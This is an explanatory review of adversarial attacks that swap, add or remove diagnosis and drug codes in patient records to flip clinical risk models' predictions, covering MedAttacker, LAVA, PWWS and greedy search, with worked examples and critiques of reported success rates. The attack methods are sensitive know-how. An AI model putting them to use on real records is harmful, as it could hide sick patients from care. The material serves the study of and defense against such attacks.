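# Attacks on clinical risk models that change the medical codes in a patient's record

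## What does a clinical risk model read, and what does it mean to attack it?

A clinical risk model takes a patient's medical history and returns a risk score, which estimates the chance of a later event such as heart failure, kidney disease or death. Hospitals use these scores to decide which patients need attention first, and insurers use them to plan for costs. An attack on a risk model deliberately changes the history to make the prediction wrong, without altering the model itself. In *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a model gave one patient a score of 0.70 for heart failure. The attack program then replaced three diagnosis codes in the record with others from the same categories, and the score fell to 0.33, low enough for the model to class the patient as not at risk.

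### From a record to an input

A patient's electronic health record (EHR) can hold laboratory results, scans and doctors' notes, but many risk models work mainly from its medical codes, the standard symbols for diagnoses, procedures and drugs. *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement. The record is a list of visits in order of time, each with its date and contents, and the codes within a visit have no order. The model predicts whether an event will happen within some window after the last visit, such as six months or a year.

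Here is an invented patient with three visits, in real codes:

| Visit | Diagnoses | Procedures | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 724.2 (lumbago, or low back pain) | none | N02BE01 (paracetamol) |
| 2 | 250.00 (type II diabetes), 305.00 (alcohol abuse) | none | A10BA02 (metformin) |
| 3 | 250.00 (type II diabetes), 496 (chronic airway obstruction) | 88.72 (ultrasound of the heart) | A10BA02 (metformin) |

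A neural network takes numbers as input, so the software first lists every code in the dataset and gives each one a fixed place in a row. Each visit is then written as a row with a one for every code it contains and a zero for every other code. This patient's history uses seven different codes. If their order in the row is 724.2, 250.00, 305.00, 496, 88.72, N02BE01, A10BA02, then the third visit has 0101101 in those seven places. The row records only whether each code is present, so it leaves out how bad the airway obstruction was and how sure the doctor was of it.

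Real rows are far longer and almost empty. The heart failure data used by Ye and colleagues, taken from insurance claims, contain 8,692 different diagnosis codes. The average patient has about 39 visits with about four codes in each, or roughly 164 codes in total. These records contain only diagnoses. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024), the other main black-box study of coded records, edits drug codes as well as diagnosis codes.

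### How the codes form trees

The diagnosis and procedure codes above come from the American version of the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). This version has 17 chapters, most of them for a body system, plus two supplements and a separate volume for procedures, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's reference page *International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-9-CM)*. American hospitals have since moved to the tenth revision, but the attack papers use older data with the older codes. The codes within a chapter form a tree, in which extra digits make a diagnosis more specific. For example, code 250.0, diabetes without complications, divides into 250.00 for type II and 250.01 for type I.

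Drugs have a tree of their own, the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system. It has five levels, which WHOCC's *Structure and principles*, from the World Health Organization's drug statistics centre in Oslo, illustrates with metformin:

- A: alimentary tract and metabolism, one of 14 main groups
- A10: drugs used in diabetes
- A10B: blood glucose lowering drugs other than insulins
- A10BA: biguanides
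- A10BA02: metformin

An attacker can use these trees to find substitute codes. Two codes under the same parent usually mean related things, so a swap between them is less likely to look odd to someone who skims the record. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, for instance, replaced the drug code N05CA with N05CD, both in N05C, the hypnotics and sedatives. But related codes are not always interchangeable. The same researchers point out that 250.00 and 250.01 are siblings in the tree yet almost never occur in one patient, since type I and type II diabetes have different causes.

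Ye and colleagues took their substitutes from a different grouping, the Clinical Classifications Software, which sorts ICD-9 codes into 285 diagnosis categories and 231 procedure categories. The US National Library of Medicine describes its basic form as a flat list rather than a tree. Some categories are broad. For example, "Spondylosis" includes both low back pain (724.2) and cervical syndrome (723.8), a neck complaint. In the example with the falling score, one swap replaced the first code with the second.

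Which edits can affect a model also depends on how finely it distinguishes codes. Some developers merge codes into groups before training to keep the rows short. If all the codes in a group share one entry in the model's input, swapping one for another leaves the input and the score unchanged. The same swap can change the score of a model with a separate entry for each of 8,692 codes.

### Three models that researchers have attacked

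The three models that Ye and colleagues attacked are all neural networks, programs whose internal numbers (the parameters) a training procedure adjusts until the scores fit the known outcomes of past patients. They also use attention, a technique in which the network computes weights that set how much each part of the input affects the result.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built theirs on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Two such networks run through the visits from the latest to the earliest, one to weight whole visits and the other to weight the features within each visit, and the weighted sum gives the score. (Their own version merged the codes into 615 groups.)

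Song, Rajan and colleagues (2017) introduced SAnD in *Attend and Diagnose*. The model follows the Transformer design, using attention instead of recurrence to relate each time step to earlier ones. It processes all the steps in parallel and condenses the results into one summary, from which it computes the score. They designed SAnD for intensive-care measurements, with 76 numbers at each time step, so an attack through diagnosis codes tests it on a kind of input it was not built for.

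*HiTANet* (Luo, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the dates of a patient's visits. A Transformer takes in the timing and contents of each visit and gives the visit a weight. A second attention step weights the time steps across the whole history, and the model combines both sets of weights to produce the score. All four of its designers later worked on *MedAttacker*, which attacks HiTANet.

### The attack as a formal problem

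Write V for the patient's record, F for the target model (the model under attack) and F(V) for the score. A threshold δ turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction: positive if F(V) is above δ, negative otherwise. Let y be the true outcome, 1 if the patient develops the disease and 0 if not. The attacker starts with a patient for whom the model's prediction is correct and looks for an edited record V′ that satisfies two conditions:

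1. The prediction for V′ differs from y.
2. V′ differs from V by at most ε edits, where an edit changes one code in one visit.

The edit budget, ε, is the maximum number of edits the attack can make. In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues set it at 5 and let the attack change at most 20 of a patient's visits. Five edits amount to about 3% of the codes in an average heart failure record. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if it makes the model miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm about a healthy one.

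The definition also assumes that the true outcome y of the original record still holds for the edited one. A changed prediction therefore counts as the model's error even if the new codes describe someone whose real risk is lower.

Anyone who knows attacks on image classifiers will notice a difference in the second condition. An image attack can add a tiny amount of noise to every pixel, too little for a person to see, and the small changes add up inside the network. Codes don't allow this. A visit cannot contain 2% of a diabetes diagnosis, so the smallest possible change is a whole code, as Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues stress, and each change is there for anyone who reads the record to see. (Continuous measurements such as blood pressure are another matter. There, small noise is possible.)

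The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of discrete edits. In the heart failure data, twenty visits contain about 85 codes. If each code has ten possible substitutes, the upper limit that Ye and colleagues set, there are about 850 ways to make a single swap and more than three trillion ways to make five. Nobody can try them all, so most of the ingenuity in the published attacks goes into deciding which ones to try.

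An attacker might also want to remove a code or add one. Ye and colleagues treat both as replacements by using an empty code as a placeholder. Removing 305.00 from a visit means replacing it with the empty code, and adding 305.00 means replacing an empty code with it. This lets them describe and count every change in the same way. In their experiments, however, the substitutes for each code are diagnosis codes from the same category, so their results are about swapping one diagnosis code for another. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues used replacement, removal and addition.

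They also dropped the fixed count from the second condition, arguing that five edits to minor complaints and five edits to major diagnoses change a patient's history by very different amounts. Instead, they require that a similarity measure between V and V′, which a separate neural network computes, stay above a set level. The objection is fair, but the new limit depends on how well that network captures clinical meaning, whereas an edit count is crude but anyone can check it.

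### How to count successes

The attack success rate is the percentage of all test patients whose predictions the attack changes from correct to wrong, so it equals the drop in the model's accuracy in percentage points. Ye and colleagues' attack on HiTANet succeeded for 426 of the 1,848 test patients in the heart failure data, a rate of 23.05%.

These success rates are not comparable with those from studies that divide by correct predictions alone. The 1,848 patients include some whom the model had misclassified before the attack, and an attack on them cannot count as a success. If the model had been right about 80% of the patients (an invented figure), the same 426 successes would be almost 29% of its correct predictions.

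An attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy on unedited records, because a useless model can also have a low rate. Three quarters of the patients in the heart failure data never develop the disease, so a model that predicts everyone is healthy would have 75% accuracy. No edit could change its prediction, so its attack success rate would be zero.

The rate also applies only to yes-or-no predictions. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked survival models, which estimate how long a patient has until an event. They report other measures for these models, mainly the concordance index (c-index), which is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order.

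### What the attacker can see

These attacks happen after training, when the model is in use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls them evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or the parameters during training. How much an attacker can achieve through evasion depends heavily on what the model returns.

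An attacker with the least access can submit a record and see only the resulting label, "high risk" or "low risk". This label-only black-box attack is hard because a change to the record can shift the score without changing the label. Suppose a patient's score is 0.70, the threshold is 0.5, and removing one code would lower the score to 0.62. The label would still be "high risk", so the attacker would learn almost nothing from removing the code.

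If the model returns the score itself, the same query (one submission of a record) reveals a drop of 0.08. The attacker can remove each code in turn and note how far the score moves, to learn which codes most affect the prediction. For 85 codes, this takes 86 queries, including one for the untouched record. Ye and colleagues and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues both call their attacks black-box, but their methods need the score because they rank edits by how far the output moves. A system that shows its users only a coloured warning flag would not provide the scores that the published versions of these attacks need.

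A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. These show how quickly the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and they cover every code at once without a long series of queries. Gradients are only a guide, because they describe small changes and the attacker can only change whole codes. Ye and colleagues consider this level of access unrealistic for most outsiders, because companies train their models on private data and offer them as cloud services. That seems right for outsiders, but a hospital that has built its own model already has this access and can use it to look for weak points before anyone else does.

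## What did the first attacks, which could see inside the model, establish?

The earliest of these studies, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018), used an attack to find which of an intensive-care patient's readings would most damage a prediction if someone recorded them wrongly. The researchers attacked their own model, with full access to its parameters, and treated the readings that the attack changed as the ones for staff to double-check. Over the next three years, other researchers attacked codes instead of measurements and looked for ways to hide the edits and choose them faster.

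### Small changes to measurements

The data came from MIMIC-III, an open database of patients treated in critical care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Sun and colleagues took 37,559 records from it. Each record had 19 measurements for each of 48 hours, or 912 values. Six of the measurements were vital signs such as heart rate, and 13 were laboratory results such as sodium. The patient died in hospital in 11.1% of the records.

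The target was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns which earlier information to keep and which to discard. It predicted death with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.909, meaning that when one patient died and another survived, it scored the one who died higher about 91% of the time.

For a record X, the attack searches for a changed record X′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

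max{Z_old(X′) − Z_new(X′), −κ} + λ · ‖X′ − X‖₁

Z_old and Z_new are the model's raw outputs for the original label and the opposite one, before it converts them into probabilities. The first part of the sum shrinks as Z_new rises toward Z_old. The constant κ, usually zero, sets how far Z_new must exceed Z_old. The second part adds up the sizes of all the changes and multiplies the total by λ, so a larger λ penalizes changes more heavily. A penalty of this form tends to leave most values unchanged. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many parts of a record at once could make it describe a different illness. Their example is an edit that gives both hypertension and heart failure to a patient who had neither.

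In each round of the search, the program computes the gradient and moves every value slightly in the direction that favours the new label. It then returns any value that has moved by less than λ to its original reading, and moves the others back by λ. The rounds continue until the prediction flips. A high λ produces a few large changes and a low λ produces many small ones, so the researchers tried several settings for each patient and kept the result that best balanced the number and size of the changes.

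The attacks targeted only patients whom the model had classified correctly. For more than half of those predicted to survive, the attack changed the prediction to death by altering about 27 of 912 values (3%). No value moved by more than 0.15 on a scale from the lowest reading in the dataset (0) to the highest (1), and the average change was below 0.02. Turning a prediction of death into one of survival was harder.

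A limit of 0.15 can still allow a change of up to 60% of the range that holds the middle half of the readings. Sun and colleagues removed outliers before they set the scale, and under their rule the whole scale is at most about four times as wide as that range. They also filled gaps in each record with averages, so the attack may have changed some values that were never measured.

To find the weak points, they gave each measurement a susceptibility score. For every hour, they multiplied the share of patients in whom the attack changed the measurement by the largest change it made, then added up the 48 hourly results. Sodium (0.64), carbon dioxide in the blood (0.61) and bicarbonate (0.57) scored highest for attacks that turned predictions of survival into predictions of death. Creatinine (1.95) and sodium (1.48) scored highest in the other direction, and body temperature had the lowest score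 or close to it in both. Many measurements were most sensitive in recent hours, but sodium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation were more sensitive earlier on.

The researchers suggested that doctors could use such a ranking to decide which laboratory tests to repeat and how often. The ranking was similar across five rounds of training on different parts of the data, which is encouraging, though all five used the same network design. The formula is a bigger concern because it uses the largest change, which can come from a single patient, and a large change means that the model was hard to move. A measurement that alters the prediction for many patients when changed slightly can therefore rank below one that had to be changed a lot. The share of patients affected would probably be a better guide on its own.

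### From measurements to codes

An attack that changes values by 0.02 is no use on a record of codes. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presented LAVA, an attack designed for such records. LAVA changes whole features and tries to change as few as possible.

In LAVA, An and colleagues used a saliency map and the model's attention weights to pick edits that are both effective and unlikely to attract notice. The saliency map, which an attacker can compute from the model's gradients, gives every input a number for how strongly the output responds to it. Attention matters for concealment because some models display the weights. RETAIN's weights, for instance, serve to explain its predictions, and a doctor who doubts a prediction may well look first at the codes with the largest weights.

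The main result is that the attacks cut the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) from 0.5 to 0.08 for models that use attention. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging a patient changes. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random ranking has an area roughly equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which would be 0.11 in Sun and colleagues' data. An AUPR of 0.08 is therefore about what a random ranking would score if 8% of patients had the outcome, and worse than random if more than 8% had it.

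Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, later reported this result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%, which would be a very different finding. A model with 8% accuracy is wrong about 92% of patients. But if 8% of patients have the outcome, a model that ranks patients at random and flags nobody has an AUPR of about 0.08 and an accuracy of 92%.

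Watson and Al Moubayed measured accuracy when they reran LAVA to test a way of detecting such attacks. LAVA cut RETAIN's accuracy from 81% to 43% for deaths in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% for high blood pressure in Henan-Renmin, a dataset with 62 examination and test results per patient. About half of the Henan-Renmin patients had high blood pressure, so the attacked model did slightly worse there than a coin toss. They called these falls similar to the original one, but the original was a fall in AUPR, which is not on the same scale as accuracy. The rerun is better read as separate evidence that LAVA works on RETAIN.

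### When a step-by-step search is good enough

A large fall in performance does not show how close an attack's edits are to the best possible ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) studied this question mathematically in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. For any set of edits S, let g(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by using some or all of the edits in S. An attacker who may make at most K edits has to find the set of that size or smaller with the highest g(S). This problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

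The usual shortcut is greedy search, which tries every possible edit, keeps the best one, then tries every possible second edit alongside it, and so on. It can miss the best set of edits when some edits have much more effect together than alone. Suppose adding either of two codes raises the score by 0.05, adding both raises it by 0.40, and adding some third code raises it by 0.06. With a budget of two edits, a greedy search adds the third code first and then has only one edit left, so it can't add the pair.

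Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, had shown that this cannot happen with certain text classifiers. For these, g is submodular, meaning that adding an edit to a set of edits never increases g by more than adding it to a subset of them would. Greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. But the guarantee for recurrent networks requires positive parameters, which can make a model less accurate.

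Wang and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing condition with a measure of how nearly it holds. Their submodularity ratio, γ, is the total gain from making each edit in a group separately, divided by the gain from making them all together, for the group where this ratio is lowest. In the example above, the two codes gain a total of 0.10 separately and 0.40 together, so γ is at most 0.25. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 22% when γ is 0.25.

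A gradient describes only small changes, so the model's actual score moves further from the gradient's prediction as edits accumulate. The main theorem shows that if this gap stays within fixed bounds, γ has a lower bound, which is higher for smoother models. Recurrent networks with standard components meet this condition, but the guarantee for an ordinary recurrent network is weak.

The theorem gives conditions under which an attacker can find good edits efficiently, but it does not establish that good edits exist. It compares greedy search with the best set of K edits, and for some patients even the best set may not change the prediction. The word "attackability" in the paper's title can therefore be misleading.

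Greedy search is also slow. In the heart failure data that Wang and colleagues used, a record has up to 200 visits and each visit could contain any of 4,130 diagnosis codes. That gives up to 826,000 single edits to try in every round. To shorten the list, they adapted orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing that builds up an approximation by repeatedly adding whichever component best fits the part still unexplained. Their version works as follows:

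1. Compute the gradient of the score for every code in every visit.
2. Shortlist the few edits with the largest gradients (between two and ten in the experiments).
3. Try each edit on the shortlist and keep the one that raises the wrong label's score the most.
4. Compute the gradients again for the edited record and repeat.

In each round, the search also revisits subsets of its earlier edits, so it can drop any edit that no longer helps. A further theorem shows that the size of the gradient bounds the gain from an edit, which justifies ignoring edits with small gradients.

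Wang and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM that predicted heart failure with 93% accuracy. They attacked the records of 500 patients, and each edit added a code to a visit or removed one from it. The ranges below cover the different shortlist sizes.

| Search method | Time limit | Success rate | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 1 hour | 100% | 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 1 minute | 98% | 1.82 to 2.06 |
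| Gradient attack from Lei and colleagues | 1 minute | 98 to 99% | 3.06 to 6.35 |
| Greedy search on a random shortlist | 1 minute | 10 to 25% | 2.98 to 3.65 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where adding a single code changed the prediction for every patient. But the attack could add any of the 4,130 codes to any visit, even if the code didn't fit the patient. Wang and colleagues left limits on which codes could be added for later work. Some of the added codes may have been diagnoses that raise the risk of heart failure, in which case the prediction should have changed. Ye and colleagues limited each edit to a swap within one category and succeeded far less often, even with up to five edits, but they attacked different models and could not see inside them.

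The researchers also compared the ordinary LSTM with two variants. One had only positive parameters, which made it more regular in the theorem's sense, and matching pursuit needed fewer edits against it (1.44 to 1.64). The other had some parameters replaced with random positive values to make it less smooth, and matching pursuit needed more edits (about 3). The researchers concluded that a more regular model is easier to attack. But the full greedy search needed only one edit per patient against all three models, so the less smooth model was as fragile as the others. Its gradients were just a poorer guide to its weak spots, and a hospital that tested it only with a gradient-based attack would overestimate its robustness.

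Like Sun and colleagues, they looked for weak points shared by many patients, and they found a single set of seven codes that worked against the positive-parameter model in general. When sensitivity was measured by changing one code at a time, five of the seven were in the more sensitive half of all codes, compared with three or four expected by chance. Three were in the top 12%, compared with about one expected by chance. With so few codes, this only weakly suggests that attacks and sensitivity tests find the same weak points.

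Even matching pursuit takes a lot of computation as the number of edits grows, because there are more subsets of earlier edits to consider. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack* (2022) later combined it with a multi-armed bandit, a procedure that uses a limited number of trials on the options that have done best so far.

In *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery for Electronic Health Records via Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) again used MIMIC-III and treated an attack as a clinical aid. Their method, TSAttack, uses the order of events in a record to choose its changes. They used it to find patterns over time to which a prediction is sensitive, so that staff could monitor them, whereas Sun and colleagues had scored individual measurements and hours.

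### What an outsider would lack

Sun and colleagues' attack needs the model's raw outputs and a new gradient in every round. LAVA needs a saliency map and the attention weights, and matching pursuit needs gradients after every edit. Ye and colleagues classify all three as white-box or gray-box attacks (a gray-box attacker knows part of the system).

The full greedy search, by contrast, uses only the model's scores. An outsider could run it in principle, but might have to submit 826,000 altered versions of one patient's record to choose a single edit. A random shortlist requires far fewer submissions and also needs no gradients, but it failed for at least three quarters of the patients in the test above. An outsider who sees only scores therefore needs another way to choose which few codes to try.

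## How does an attacker who sees only the score choose which codes to change?

The first methods came from attacks on text classifiers, programs that sort film reviews or news stories into categories. A text attack swaps words for synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong label, much as an attacker can swap codes until a risk model gives the wrong prediction. Ye and colleagues ran several text attacks on patients' records by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. They then combined ideas from these attacks in a new one, MedAttacker, which they posted in 2021 and presented at a bioinformatics conference in 2022.

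Attacks on text and attacks on medical codes both search for the few changes that matter, but they differ in other ways. The codes within a visit have no order, unlike the words in a text. Some text attacks also work partly by misspelling words, which would make a code invalid.

### Ranking codes by saliency

The simplest of the borrowed searches works as follows:

1. Remove each code in turn and note how far the score moves. This is the code's saliency score.
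2. Take the code with the highest saliency score, try each of its substitutes and keep the one that moves the score furthest towards the wrong prediction.
3. Go on to the next code in the ranking, and stop when the prediction flips or the edit budget runs out.

Full greedy search retests every possible edit before each choice. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared it on text with a search that ranks the words once. If an attack may change every word, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the queries for full greedy search but only doubles them for the ranked search. However, the ranking comes from the unedited text. After the first swap, some of the remaining words may matter more than before and others less, and the ranked search doesn't measure them again.

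Yoo and colleagues also measured how often each search succeeded. One target was BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. With synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, full greedy search succeeded for 63.2% of reviews and used an average of 1,480 queries per success. A search that ranked the words by deletion, as in the steps above, succeeded for 54.3% with 238 queries. A search that took the words in random order, but still chose the best synonym for each, succeeded for 53.9% with 118 queries.

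The ranking therefore added almost nothing in this test, and the attack's success depended mostly on the choice of substitute. The order probably matters more for patients' records, because an attacker limited to five edits has to choose them carefully, whereas the text attacks could change nearly every word in a review.

### How PWWS combines two scores

A saliency score measures how much the prediction depends on a code, but not whether replacing it with any of the available substitutes would change the prediction much. A model may rely heavily on a code for chronic airway obstruction and still treat every other code in its category the same way. Swapping the code for one of those would then hardly change the prediction, even though removing it would change the prediction a lot.

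Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, dealt with this by measuring both effects. Their method, PWWS, first finds the best substitute for each word. It records ΔP, the amount by which this swap lowers the probability of the correct label. It also computes the word's saliency score, S. It then ranks word number i by

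H_i = ΔP_i × e^(S_i) / (e^(S_1) + e^(S_2) + … + e^(S_n))

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns the n saliency scores into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS makes the swaps in order of H until the label changes. It computes both the order and the substitutes from the original text and does not update them after each swap.

In an invented example, removing code X moves the score by 0.20, but its best swap moves it by only 0.05. Removing code Y moves the score by 0.05, and its best swap moves it by 0.09. Ranking by saliency alone puts X first. PWWS multiplies each swap's effect by a saliency weight, e^0.20 = 1.22 for X and e^0.05 = 1.05 for Y, which gives 0.061 and 0.095. It then divides both by the same total, which doesn't change their order, so Y comes first. The weights are close even though X's saliency is four times Y's. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the PWWS order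 therefore mostly follows the effect of the swaps, and saliency decides close cases.

The extra measurements help when the attacker can make only a few edits. Ren and colleagues used PWWS to cut a film review classifier's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% by changing 3.81% of the words. A saliency ranking with the same synonyms cut accuracy to 9.64% but changed 14.38% of the words. Ye and colleagues also found that PWWS did better than a saliency ranking on all three of their patient datasets, by two to three percentage points on average. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found that PWWS did better too when they adapted both searches to another hospital's records.

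### A record on which greedy search fails

All these searches can miss edits that work only in combination. This can happen when a chronic diagnosis is recorded at several visits, because deleting one entry may not change the score while another remains.

An invented patient has three visits with one code in each. Visits 1 and 3 record chronic airway obstruction (496), and visit 2 records hypertension (401.9). Each code has a single substitute. The score is 0.70, and the attacker can make at most two edits to bring it below a threshold of 0.5.

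| Codes swapped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 401.9 in visit 2 | 0.62 |
| 496 in visit 1 | 0.68 |
| 496 in visit 3 | 0.67 |
| 401.9 in visit 2 and 496 in visit 1 | 0.60 |
| 401.9 in visit 2 and 496 in visit 3 | 0.59 |
| 496 in visits 1 and 3 | 0.46 |

Full greedy search swaps the hypertension code first because that lowers the score the most. Its best second edit brings the score to 0.59, and the attack fails because it has no edits left. PWWS makes the same two swaps and also fails. The only pair of edits that succeeds is the two that looked weakest at the start.

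A search that picks two of the three visits at random has a one in three chance of picking the right pair. If it fails, it can start again from the original record, and after ten attempts the chance of having found the pair is about 98%. Restarting takes more queries, since most attempts fail.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of greedy attacks on text. Each change such an attack locks in leaves fewer combinations it can still reach, and the first change may already rule out the best one.

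### How MedAttacker draws its edits

MedAttacker is a modified version of an earlier attack on text, which Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to Attack* and Ye and colleagues call RL-Attack. RL-Attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. It first gives every word in a sentence an equal chance of selection, and gives each word's substitutes equal chances too. It then draws a set of words and substitutes, makes the swaps one by one and stops if the model's predicted label changes. Otherwise, it adjusts the probabilities and draws again.

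MedAttacker starts from unequal probabilities, which it bases on two measurements. One is the contribution score of each visit. For visit t, this is

ξ_t = F(v_1, …, v_t) − F(v_1, …, v_(t−1))

where F is the model's score for a history that ends at the visit shown. If the first three visits give a score of 0.40 and the first four give 0.55, then the fourth visit contributes 0.15. The other measurement is the saliency score of each code, F(V) − F(V − c), which is the difference between the scores with and without code c. Ye and colleagues normalize the contribution scores into probabilities for the visits, and the saliency scores into probabilities for the codes within each visit.

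The attack then proceeds in episodes. Each episode starts from the original record and runs as follows:

1. Draw a visit at random, using the visit probabilities.
2. Draw a code from that visit, using the code probabilities.
3. Try every substitute for the code and keep the one that changes the score the most.
4. Repeat from step 1 until the prediction flips or the edit budget runs out.
5. If the prediction has not flipped, update the probabilities and begin a new episode.

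Only the position is random. Once the attack has drawn a code, it chooses the substitute in the same greedy way as PWWS.

The contribution score depends on the order of the visits, which Ye and colleagues present as an advantage because it takes account of the information from earlier visits. But this also means that a visit that only repeats earlier diagnoses would get a low score. In the invented example, visit 3 only repeats what visit 1 recorded, so the attack would seldom draw it. The search can still succeed with poor starting probabilities. If these were 60%, 30% and 10% for visits 1, 2 and 3, and an episode never drew the same visit twice, it would find the right pair, visits 1 and 3, about 22% of the time.

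### How it learns from failed attempts

The reward for each edit is the score change that the best substitute produces. The update uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that credits each choice with its own reward and with part of the rewards that follow. For step ℓ of an episode with ε edits, the credit is

G_ℓ = r_ℓ + γ·r_(ℓ+1) + γ²·r_(ℓ+2) + … + γ^(ε−1−ℓ)·r_(ε−1)

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and Ye and colleagues use 0.95. The algorithm then changes the probabilities to make each choice more likely in proportion to its credit:

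Θ ← Θ + α · Σ_ℓ G_ℓ · ∇log π(a_ℓ | s_ℓ)

Here Θ is the set of all the probabilities the attack adjusts, and π(a_ℓ | s_ℓ) is the probability of choosing position a_ℓ when the record is in state s_ℓ. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change Θ to raise that probability. The attacker computes this gradient in their own program, so the attack still needs only scores from the target model. The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment.

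The invented patient shows why later rewards matter. Swapping 496 in visit 1 lowers the score by only 0.02, but swapping it in visit 3 as well then lowers the score by another 0.22. The first edit gets a credit of 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.22, or about 0.23. If the attack instead begins with hypertension and continues with visit 3, the first edit gets 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 0.11. The edit that sets up a large later drop therefore earns about twice as much credit, although its immediate effect is a quarter of the size. (This patient's prediction has already flipped, so the attack has nothing left to learn here. The credit would matter for a longer record that needed more edits.)

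With the discount of 0.4 that Zang and colleagues used, the two credits would be almost equal, at about 0.11 and 0.09. But their learning rates, which control how fast the probabilities change, were much higher, at 0.2 for words and 0.5 for substitutes, compared with 0.001 in MedAttacker. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because their effect also depends on how the program stores the probabilities. Still, it is unclear how much MedAttacker can learn in a single attack, and it has to start again with each patient because the probabilities refer to that patient's visits and codes.

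### Which way the score should move

The printed formula for the best substitute contains a trap for anyone who wants to reproduce the attack. It selects the code c that maximizes

F(V with c in place of the original code) − F(V)

This raises the risk score as much as possible, which is correct when the attacker wants the model to flag a healthy patient. For a high-risk patient, the attacker needs to lower the score, so the formula needs the opposite sign. Ye and colleagues nevertheless introduce the formula using a high-risk patient as the example.

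The formulas for the starting probabilities have the opposite bias, favouring visits and codes that raise the score, which are the right ones to attack in a high-risk patient. A program that followed all the formulas literally would pick the right codes in that patient's record, then replace them with the codes that made the patient look sickest. The original program evidently did not do this, since the score in the published example falls from 0.70 to 0.33. PWWS avoids the problem by measuring every effect as a fall in the probability of the correct label. The same change would fix MedAttacker's formulas for both high-risk and low-risk patients.

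### How often the attacks succeeded

Ye and colleagues tested the attacks on separate insurance claims datasets for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. In each, a quarter of the patients developed the condition. The kidney disease and dementia records are about as long as the heart failure records, averaging 39 and 41 visits and between four and five codes per visit. The limits were again five edits, 20 visits and ten substitutes per code. If a category had more than ten codes, the researchers picked ten at random.

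These are the average success rates over the three target models:

| Attack | Heart failure (1,848 test patients) | Kidney disease (1,686) | Dementia (1,431) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| TextBugger | 6.11% | 8.38% | 5.40% |
| DeepWordBug | 6.42% | 8.62% | 5.80% |
| Saliency ranking | 8.19% | 11.68% | 11.86% |
| RL-Attack | 9.34% | 11.37% | 10.76% |
| PWWS | 10.52% | 14.33% | 14.91% |
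| MedAttacker | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |

TextBugger and DeepWordBug did worse than the other attacks, as expected of text attacks that normally rely on misspellings. The rates are again shares of the whole test set, not of the correct predictions, but the attacks can still be compared because they all faced the same models and patients.

The guided search clearly beats random edits in the table, but the random attack is a weak baseline because it chose both the codes and their substitutes at random. A harder test would have been to choose the codes at random and use the best substitute for each, like the random-order search that did so well on text.

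MedAttacker's advantage over PWWS is much less certain. The gap is 1.31 percentage points for heart failure, 0.22 for kidney disease and 0.39 for dementia, or about 24, 4 and 6 patients per model. MedAttacker had the highest rate in six of the nine pairings of dataset and model, and PWWS did in the other three.

Ye and colleagues give no error bars, although MedAttacker draws its edits at random and another run would give different counts. The choice of test patients adds further uncertainty. If each of the two attacks succeeded with 20 kidney patients whom the other missed, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about six patients, more than the four observed. The heart failure result is better evidence for MedAttacker, but it also needs repeated runs.

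### Which parts of the method help

Ye and colleagues tested what each part of MedAttacker contributes by removing one part at a time and attacking HiTANet on the heart failure data again.

| Version | Success rate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MedAttacker | 23.05% | |
| Equal starting probabilities | 22.19% | 0.86 |
| No separate choice of visit | 20.83% | 2.22 |
| Substitutes drawn at random | 18.02% | 5.03 |

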